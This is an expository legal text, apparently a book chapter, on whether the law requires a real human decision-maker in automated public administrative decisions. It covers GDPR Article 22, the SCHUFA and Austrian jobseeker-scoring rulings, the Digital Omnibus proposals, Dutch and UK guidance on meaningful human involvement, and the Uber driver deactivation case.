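# Legal rights to a human decision-maker in automated public decisions

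## Where the law can require a person in a public decision

A public body makes an administrative decision when it uses a power given by legislation to decide something about a particular person or case, such as whether to grant a pension, refuse a visa, refund a tax or pay for a carer. Software now does some, and sometimes all, of this work, which is called automated decision-making. *Public law litigation in the automated state*, by the British legal charity Public Law Project, describes a register that listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025.

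The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed a "right to human decision", according to *The right to human decision*. The phrase usually means that a person with the final say can review what an algorithm decided. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which are not law. The binding rules differ. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the Australian case *Pintarich*, judges had to settle whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all. What each of these laws guarantees depends on how public decisions are made, with or without a computer.

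### Who holds the power to decide

"Decision" has a narrower meaning in administrative law than in ordinary speech. In Australian federal law, it broadly means something final, or at least operative and determinative, that affects an individual, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). An intermediate finding, such as that the applicant lives alone, does not usually count, even if the rest of the process depends on it. A program that only scores applications therefore does not "decide" them, even if the outcome depends heavily on the score. The department acknowledges that some automated steps may influence the outcome so much that they deserve the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

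Legislation gives the power to decide to a particular person, such as a minister, the head of a department or an officer whom the head appoints. By default, that person must use the power personally. One person could not make every decision in a tax office, so the law has long allowed exceptions. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) sets out the two most important. The first is delegation, in which a delegate receives the power under an express provision, decides in their own name and must use their own judgement. The person who delegated the power can issue guidelines but cannot dictate the result, unless the legislation allows it. The second is the Carltona principle, named after an English case about a minister's power to take possession of land. Under this principle, an official acts for the minister, and the official's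 decision is legally the minister's own.

The judges in *Carltona* gave two grounds for this. Ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, and the minister still answers to parliament for what the official does. In *R (Forsey) v Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court*, the English High Court added that the official must be suitably qualified. The minister may have to attend to a case personally where a power can have drastic consequences for someone, or where the statute reserves it to the minister. Administrative Law Matters, a legal blog, discusses an Australian dispute of this kind from 2023, in which people asked the immigration minister to use a personal power in their favour. The requests never reached him because junior officials had screened them out, which is the kind of task a good deal of software also does. The High Court of Australia held that the officials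 had gone too far.

None of these arrangements fits a computer well. Australia's statute on interpreting legislation lets a delegate act on the delegate's own "opinion, belief or state of mind", and it is hard to say what that would be for a program. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), the work plan of the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, says that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that it is unclear whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to discharge a particular statutory function. New Zealand had no overarching law on automated decisions when its government ordered a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Australia has gone furthest towards settling the question, by legislating case by case. Its Attorney-General's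 Department found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions.

### Discretion, rules and two kinds of software

In a rule-bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are established. If the law grants a payment to every applicant over 18, for example, an official who finds that an applicant is 19 must pay. Discretion is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the individual case. Evaluative tests, such as whether a payment is for a charitable purpose, fall between the two. They have a right answer in theory, but people often dispute it in practice.

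Australia's federal bill drafters decide what a machine should do mainly by how much human cognition the decision requires. The more it requires, the riskier it is to automate, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) gives discretions and evaluative judgements as typical examples of decisions that require it. A program may apply its preset criteria to someone whose circumstances call for something else. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel jobseekers' income support without considering their circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*.

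The software comes in two broad kinds. In a fixed-rule system, a programmer writes the rules in advance. Most automation in the Australian federal government is of this kind, and much of it just calculates a rate of payment from a formula in the legislation. A machine-learning system infers its rules from past cases. It might, for example, use patterns in old applications and the decisions on them to estimate whether a new application meets the charitable-purpose test. Even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Samiul Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the reliability of such a system depends on the data it learned from, its design and how well it was tested.

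A fully automated system's output takes effect as the decision, whereas a decision-support system scores, ranks or recommends, and an official formally decides. This distinction doesn't depend on the software's complexity, since a crude fixed-rule program can decide alone and a sophisticated learning system may only advise. The official's role in decision support varies widely, as two of the Attorney-General's Department's examples show, though both count as decisions by a person. In one, a computer compiles the relevant data, without analysis, for an official to read. In the other, it produces a recommendation, and the official signs with no significant analysis of their own.

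Nevada's employment department proposed using generative AI to read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then review and sign. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the purpose was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee clearly has the power to reject the recommendation, but it is less clear whether five minutes is enough to find a reason to do so, or whether many referees will want the investigation that follows.

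### One application and four places for a person

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 81, applies for publicly funded care at home. Under the statute, also hypothetical, the head of the care agency must accept any resident over 65 with a doctor's certificate, and may then approve as many weekly hours of help as are appropriate to the resident's needs. Only the number of hours is discretionary. The agency uses a machine-learning system trained on ten years of past awards, and the system proposes nine hours for Ruth. The form has no box for the fact that her daughter, who did the cooking and washing, moved abroad in March.

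The law can first require a person before Ruth fills in anything, when the legislature decides whether a computer may make the decision at all. It could authorise a program to check her age and residence but leave the decision about her hours to an official. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel holds that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, so if the statute doesn't grant it, a person should make the decision.

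At the decision stage, the law can require an official to consider Ruth's case before the nine hours become her award. Article 22 applies here because it restricts decisions that no human has meaningfully taken part in. Ordinary administrative law also applies, since an official who has a discretion must exercise it. A telephone call at this stage would bring out the news about the daughter.

A third possibility is to put someone in charge of the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In a later checklist (2026), the EDPS calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. The AI Act's duties mostly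 concern this kind of oversight, although they also cover the ability to disregard a single output. A supervisor might notice that awards to people living alone have drifted downwards and stop the system, whereas officials working file by file would each see only an odd case. But the supervisor could do this job perfectly without ever learning about an individual case such as Ruth's.

The last point at which the law can require a person is review, once the nine hours are in force. Ruth might ask the agency to reconsider. If that fails, she might have merits review, in which a tribunal or other reviewer looks at the facts afresh and can substitute its own decision, or judicial review, in which a court checks only whether the decision was lawful. According to the Law Commission, internal reconsideration settles many more British social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals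 do, and success rates on appeal are high in some areas. Those success rates reflect poorly on the original decisions. Review also has to fit with the earlier steps. For example, if an official has already replaced the system's nine hours with eleven, there is a question of whether Ruth can take the eleven to a tribunal. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) tells those who instruct its drafters to consider how review fits with earlier steps while they are designing the statute.

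Review protects Ruth only if she knows that something went wrong and has the energy to pursue it, and she lives on nine hours of help in the meantime. The Attorney-General's Department likewise concludes from Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by automated income matching, that a great deal of harm can happen before complaints and court cases stop it.

### Why ask for a human, and why not

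People who want an official to decide usually want attention to their own case. In a policy paper by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, one constituent accepts automation where entitlement rests on "inflexible criteria" but totally opposes AI as the sole decision-maker where a decision involves discretion or subjectivity. Another wants oversight by someone who understands the nuance of complex lives. People also want someone answerable for the decision, which was half the reasoning in *Carltona*, and someone they can argue with, who might change their mind after hearing about their family circumstances.

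The reply is that officials are slow, inconsistent and biased too. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for such a right and found that none supports it in general. (No source connects his argument with Samiul Huq's.) Human judgement suffers from mental shortcuts, implicit prejudice and random variation; he cites research on asylum cases in which relevant factors explained only about a third of the outcomes. He also rejects the claim that machines are distinctively opaque, since other people's minds are opaque too and officials often give no reasons. On dignity, he argues that an applicant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings than to deal with an impersonal program.

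Huq tests this against a hard example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that every system makes some mistakes, including human ones. In his view, Taylor can fairly demand only a system without avoidable flaws, and scarce staff time may prevent more errors if it is used to test the whole system rather than recheck single cases. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up his idea of a right to better decisions, whether from people or machines. Lobel goes further in *Automation Rights* (2024), proposing a right to demand automation where it outperforms people.

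This argument is strong for predictions that someone can later check, but much weaker for Ruth's hours, even by Huq's own criteria. He would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component and from those where there is no sound measure of the thing to predict. Ten years of past awards record what officials granted under past budgets rather than what people needed. A tool that drafts rulings from hearing transcripts shows that some of his technical limits are out of date, but better software does not turn a record of old awards into a measure of need. On answerability, I think a minister can answer to parliament for a bad program as well as for a bad official, provided somebody can find out what the program did.

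The EDPS quotes a warning from Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that systems combining people and machines can "foster the worst of both worlds", when the person slows the machine down and the machine's speed leaves the person too little time to exercise judgement. Whether Ruth benefits from an official's involvement therefore depends on what the official has to do, and when.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

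Huq points out that people choose a system's design, select its data and maintain it, so every existing system would satisfy a right to "some human involvement". He argues that, to mean anything, the right must concern a person who comes in after the machine has classified the particular applicant. The EDPS, building on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, adds that this person needs a means of intervening, relevant information, real authority to override, and working conditions that allow enough time. The four questions that follow apply to every rule in the chapters below.

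1. Must a person act at all, or is human involvement merely possible or available on request?
2. Must the person act before the decision takes effect?
3. Does the person have the power to change the outcome?
4. Does the person have the time and the information to use that power?

Sterz and colleagues also say the overseer should have "fitting intentions" and care about getting fair results. A legislature cannot easily require that, but an agency can undermine it by setting targets for the number of cases closed.

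Compliance is nominal when the answer to the first question is yes but the person still cannot, or in practice does not, affect the result. Lack of power is the clearest form. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Lack of time or information is harder to see from outside, because the official's signature looks the same whether or not the official had enough of both. Lateness is a different defect. A tribunal member who later reconsiders Ruth's hours may have full power, a complete file and an afternoon to read it. That is real human involvement, but it comes after Ruth has had too little help for six months.

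The words "in practice does not" also cover an official who has every power and resource the law can provide but approves each nine-hour proposal because the system is usually right. Identifying such cases requires evidence of what officials do with the recommendations they receive, which the text of the statute cannot provide.

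## The European right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link the files of public bodies through each citizen's national identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, which contains the earliest precursor of Article 22. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law also let people find out and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

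The French rule applied only to decisions that assessed human behaviour, so it did not cover a program that calculated a pension from a date of birth and a contribution record.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the idea across the Union. It required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. In its 1992 draft, the European Commission had warned that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" of a computer's result. That concern is about officials who have the final say, but Article 15 covered only decisions in which no human did. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same mismatch.

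The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22(1) gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike the directive, it does not require the processing to evaluate personal aspects, so profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, is only one example of what the article covers. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities give the example of a speeding fine issued purely on evidence from a camera, which involves no profiling. The pension calculation that the French law of 1978 did not cover therefore falls within Article 22.

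Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Public bodies rely mostly on the second exception, which a later chapter covers.

### What counts as a decision, and which ones matter

The article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has the required effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the term may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term more broadly than Australian federal law does, and a score alone can qualify.

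The word "solely" limits the article more than any other. A decision is not solely automated if an official takes a real part in it. Token participation doesn't count, and the next chapter covers how regulators and courts tell the difference. But even when an official makes the final decision, a score that weighs heavily in it can itself be an automated decision, as the SCHUFA case below established.

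The required effect is rarely in doubt when public bodies make decisions under statute. The legal effects listed in the 2018 guidelines include the grant or denial of a social benefit such as housing or child benefit, refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship. Ruth's award of nine hours of home care would also qualify, because it fixes what the agency owes her. The text doesn't require the effect to be bad, so it covers automatic grants as well as automatic refusals.

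Steps that come before an entitlement changes are harder to classify. When a program selects benefit claimants for a fraud check, for example, the selection itself does not change their payments or their legal position. Under the guidelines, the test in such cases is whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A check that consists of one letter probably would not meet that standard, but one that suspends a claimant's rent money for two months probably would.

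### Prohibition or right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about what a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision requires. Some read it as a prohibition, under which a public body must not make the decision by machine alone unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. Others read it as something like a right to object, which lets the body automate the decision until someone asks it to stop.

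The 1995 directive left room for either a ban on solely automated decisions or a right that individuals had to invoke. German law prohibited such decisions, while the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 let individuals send a written notice requiring that none be made about them. The British version gave little protection to people who didn't know that a decision was automated or that they could send a notice.

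The best arguments for the narrower reading, that Article 22 applies only when a person invokes it, come from the drafting of the GDPR. Article 22 sits in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object, and the procedural rules in Article 12 refer to requests under Articles 15 to 22. In a directive on police data adopted the same day, by contrast, the EU legislature required member states to provide for automated decisions "to be prohibited". The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued for the narrower reading on these grounds in 2021.

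The data protection authorities took the opposite view in their guidelines, reading the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions support this reading, because one of them is explicit consent, and it would be odd to require consent to a practice that is lawful until the person objects. The guidelines also cite the article's purpose, since a right that depends on someone objecting protects few people against a process they can't see.

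The Court of Justice settled the matter in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, which the person affected does not have to invoke. The care agency would therefore have to involve an official, or find an exception, before it sent Ruth anything. If no exception applies, a person must act before the decision takes effect, but the wording of Article 22(1) does not specify what power, time or information the official must have.

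### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit information agency, is a private company that sells banks and shops scores for how likely people are to pay their debts. It calculates a person's score by comparing them with groups of people with similar characteristics and known payment records. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

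OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act against the company. She then sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

SCHUFA had a good argument on a natural reading of the words. It only produces the score; the bank decides whether to refuse credit, and a bank employee may review the file first. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken much the same view in 2014 under the older law, when it held that a decision was automated only if the lender acted exclusively on the score without any further examination.

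The Court of Justice came to the opposite conclusion because it held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability, which happens before the bank decides on the loan. That calculation was fully automated and plainly profiling. It also affected the person significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

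Because this approach treats the agency's score as a decision, the bank clerk's later review is largely irrelevant, since it cannot change how the agency produced the score. If the loan refusal were the only decision, a clerk who looked at the file could take the whole process outside Article 22.

The Court said explicitly that it wanted to close a gap. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe her one, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

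Under the ruling, whether a scoring agency complies with the law depends, awkwardly, on how its customers behave. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two lenders, one of which rejects everyone below a cut-off while the other treats the score as one item among twenty. The agency has made a decision about the person in the first case but apparently not in the second, although it did the same thing both times. The Court also did not define "strongly". The facts before it were close to the extreme, and a score that settles seven cases in ten would be much harder to classify.

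The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring qualified as a law authorising it.

### The Austrian jobseekers

SCHUFA concerned private companies and a contract. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning to a public body.

The Austrian employment service (AMS) developed a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It placed people in the high group if they had at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' employment within the next seven months, in the low group if they had less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' employment within two years, and in the middle group otherwise. AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. The inputs included age,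 sex, citizenship, education, health, past employment and the local labour market. One published version of the model subtracted 0.14 from a jobseeker's total for being a woman, 0.67 for a health impairment and 0.70 for being 50 or over, then converted the total into a probability. Because the model was a logistic regression, subtracting 0.70 roughly halved the estimated odds.

Counsellors would see the result, discuss it with the jobseeker and have the last word on the group. On paper, this was decision support.

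In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered AMS to stop using the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS found a proper legal basis for it. The authority doubted that the counsellors' power to make the final decision would mean much in practice. AMS appealed, and that December the Federal Administrative Court set the order aside. The court accepted that the counsellors made the decisions and that AMS had instructed them not to adopt the computer's result unquestioningly. The authority then took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, and the planned nationwide launch did not go ahead.

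The Supreme Administrative Court ruled on 21 December 2023 that, after SCHUFA, a counsellor's formal right to choose the group no longer settled whether the decision was solely automated. Calculating the chance could itself be the automated decision if the result decisively determined the group in practice. Instructions and training for counsellors could not rule this out by themselves, because they don't show how counsellors actually use the result. The lower court had not established enough about how they used it, so the Supreme Administrative Court annulled its decision.

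The ruling sent the dispute back to the Federal Administrative Court, where the central issue is now how much the counsellors actually relied on the score. It did not find the system unlawful. It is still the more important of the two rulings for public decisions, because AMS both produced the score and made the decision. In SCHUFA, one company scored and another decided, and much of the Court's concern was that this split would leave the person unprotected. If the reasoning also holds within a single body, it applies to almost any agency whose officials work from a score, including the one that assesses Ruth.

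This is difficult in practice because AMS would have had to show how its counsellors treated the results before the system was in full use anywhere. A pilot could supply some of the evidence, for instance by recording how often counsellors moved someone to another group and the reasons they gave. But a low rate of changes would be ambiguous, since counsellors may leave a result alone because it is right or because they have stopped checking.

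### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also entitles people subject to a decision under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, and a court later confirmed that it had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, refused to do so, saying the company had now told her enough. The Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to explain.

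The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The company could not meet this duty by giving her a mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be intelligible to her. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. Such an explanation could say that she would have passed the check if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

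Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the company must first give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case where it would reveal a trade secret.

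An explanation like this would help Ruth indirectly. The agency might tell her that she would have received twelve hours if she had been unable to climb stairs, and one hour fewer if she had been under 80. It could not tell her how much her daughter's departure mattered, because the system never had that information. But a list of the information the system used would let her notice what was missing and raise it with an official or a tribunal. She would still have to ask for the explanation, and by then the nine hours would probably be in force.

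The right applies to the same decisions as Article 22. If an official sets Ruth's hours without drawing strongly on the system's figure, the case law on automated decisions does not require the agency to explain the system's logic to her, although other rules may require it to give reasons.

### Decisions outside the GDPR

The GDPR protects living people and applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. A company that loses a public grant because of a fully automated assessment therefore has no claim under Article 22, although a self-employed plumber in the same position might. The article also does not cover decisions about places and groups. If a health authority uses anonymous statistics to choose which clinics to close, thousands of patients may be affected even though no decision was made about any of them using their personal data.

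Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR when police forces, prosecutors and prison services process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or to carry out sentences. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. It has no exceptions for consent or contracts. It is narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because a legal effect counts only if it is adverse. The same public body can move from one regime to the other. A benefits office that checks a claim would normally be under the GDPR, but the directive may apply if the office has criminal investigation powers and opens a fraud case.

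### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the proposal as COM(2025) 837. The Commission's new wording for Article 22, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing grounds applies.

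The Commission presented this as a matter of legal certainty. After SCHUFA, the new wording would arguably have changed little in strict law, because automated decisions would still have been unlawful outside the three grounds. In one way it was clearer than the old text, since nobody could read "only where" as a right that people must invoke. But it turned an individual right into a list of conditions for the organisation, and courts may well interpret exceptions to a right more strictly than conditions for a permission.

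The more concrete change was to the exception for contracts, which at present applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. According to the 2018 guidelines, it is not necessary if there is another effective and less intrusive way to achieve the same goal, and a human decision will often be one. The Commission wanted the exception to apply even if the decision could be taken in some other way. An accompanying recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) said that the organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, so it would not have had to compare them with a human decision.

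European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to this change. Its *Assessment of the first draft* warned that the change could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, and recommended that the legislators leave the article as it was. The danger was greater for bank customers than for people who depend on public services, because public agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law, and that ground would have stayed the same. Ruth's position would hardly have changed, but someone applying for a flat from a municipal landlord might have been affected, because a tenancy is a contract.

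Another part of the package could have weakened Article 22 indirectly. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it describes. The care agency knows who Ruth is, but if it sent her file to an outside company under a code number and got a score back, that company might have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to its work. If that argument had succeeded, it would have reopened part of the gap that SCHUFA closed, because the scoring company would again have had no obligations to the person.

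The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped both changes in its compromise text of 20 February 2026. EDRi's analysis confirms that the text deleted the amendment to Article 22 and its recital.

The recital soon returned, with new wording, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised text of 21 May. It first restates the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, then says that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could also have made it. This fits the wider pattern that Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described in June, in which much of what remained of the GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but judges use them to interpret the law, so the Commission could get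 much of what it wanted on contracts without any change to Article 22.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The article also covers AI training, cookies and security incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, which suggests that automated decisions were no longer among the main points of dispute.

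Parliament has been slower. Its members presented a first draft report on 13 July, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). The draft would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the Commission's relaxations, as MLex reported in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, which it must do before negotiating a final text with the Council. On the anniversary of the proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies appealed to legislators not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). As of December 2026, the original wording of Article 22 remains in force, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

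## How regulators and courts test whether human involvement is real

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on automated decisions. Suppose the care agency gives one official a list of 400 proposed awards and a button marked "approve", and she presses it 400 times in a morning. A person has now approved Ruth's nine hours, so on a literal reading the decision is no longer solely automated, and Ruth loses the protection of the article even though she gained nothing from the official's involvement.

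The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

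An arrangement can fail on any of these points. A clerk whose software accepts only nine hours has no authority to change the figure, whatever her job description says. Another clerk may be able to change it but not know how much help a frail 81-year-old needs with washing and cooking. An experienced social worker who sees the proposed hours but not the doctor's certificate can't consider all the relevant data.

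The test is harder to apply to an official who agrees with the machine, since the authorities almost certainly didn't mean that people must change a result to influence it. A more sensible reading is that an official influences a result if she would have changed it had the file given her a reason to. The passage doesn't mention time, but an official who reviews 400 files in a four-hour morning has an average of 36 seconds for each.

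### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried to turn these few sentences into practical instructions. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on the guidelines, academic literature, the experience of AP staff and the little case law available.

The AP published the final version on 23 July 2025, with sections on people, technology and design, process, and governance. Assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). In Ruth's case, an official could confirm that the system had her age, address and medical certificate right and still miss that her daughter has moved abroad. In its draft, the AP also argued that assessors must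 have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted the public on its draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that respondents wanted firmer legal definitions and more examples, and that several asked what legal status the document had. Because the document is guidance, a court may disagree with it.

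The AP had already applied the idea to public bodies. The Dutch tax, benefits and customs services use software to select returns and applications for closer attention, and in April 2024 the government asked the AP how Article 22 affected this. The AP replied that October in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to a government answer to parliament published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the AP advised that the services need no specific legal basis for automated selection if they use it only to judge whether to take a step such as asking questions or gathering information. Any consequences for the person must follow only after an official has meaningfully handled the case, and some further conditions apply.

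Under this approach, a program could select Ruth's application for a check, but the agency could not freeze her care until an official had looked into it. The official would also have to gather facts to find out whether anything was wrong, which is better than being given a finished figure to approve. The advice does less for people the software selects every year, because repeated requests for documents are a burden even if each check ends well.

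### The British definition

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement ...". Parliament thus put the regulators' idea into statute but did not mention authority, competence or relevant data. The only guidance it gave is that anyone assessing whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or loosen the definition without a new act.

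The words "in the taking of the decision" help establish when a human must be involved. If Ruth complains and an official then reconsiders her hours, however thoroughly, that official has not taken part in the original decision.

This definition helps determine who can use the safeguards in Article 22C, which a later chapter covers. They protect people against significant automated decisions and include the right to obtain human intervention. Huq points out that they do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If an official's approval of a machine's recommendation counts as meaningful involvement, Ruth has no right to human intervention under Article 22C, because legally a human has already taken part in the decision.

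The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, filled in much of the missing detail in AI guidance it wrote under the old Article 22. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation and must not apply it routinely. They have to weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

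That warning is a sensible approach to officials who always agree with the system. A high rate of agreement does not by itself make the arrangement inadequate, but the organisation then needs other evidence that people are checking.

### Uber, Ola and two reviewers in Kraków

The best-known court test of such evidence concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers by applying dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the two employees to examine facts beyond the software's findings. They also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

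On paper this is a stronger safeguard than most public agencies offer. EU Law Analysis (2021) explained that the parties in the deactivation case argued mostly about whether the decision was "solely" automated. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account, and the drivers appealed.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three of the drivers. It accepted that Uber had described a review, but Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions. Nobody had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

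The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The software and the risk team were the same in all four cases, so the interview made the difference. The guidelines do not require an interview, and a careful reviewer could reach a sound decision from the documents alone. But the driver knows whether a conversation took place, so there is evidence of it besides the company's own files. A conversation also gives the reviewer information that the software did not have. In Ruth's case, a ten-minute telephone call would do both. However, a company could respond to the ruling by holding a short, scripted interview and still doing whatever the software recommends.

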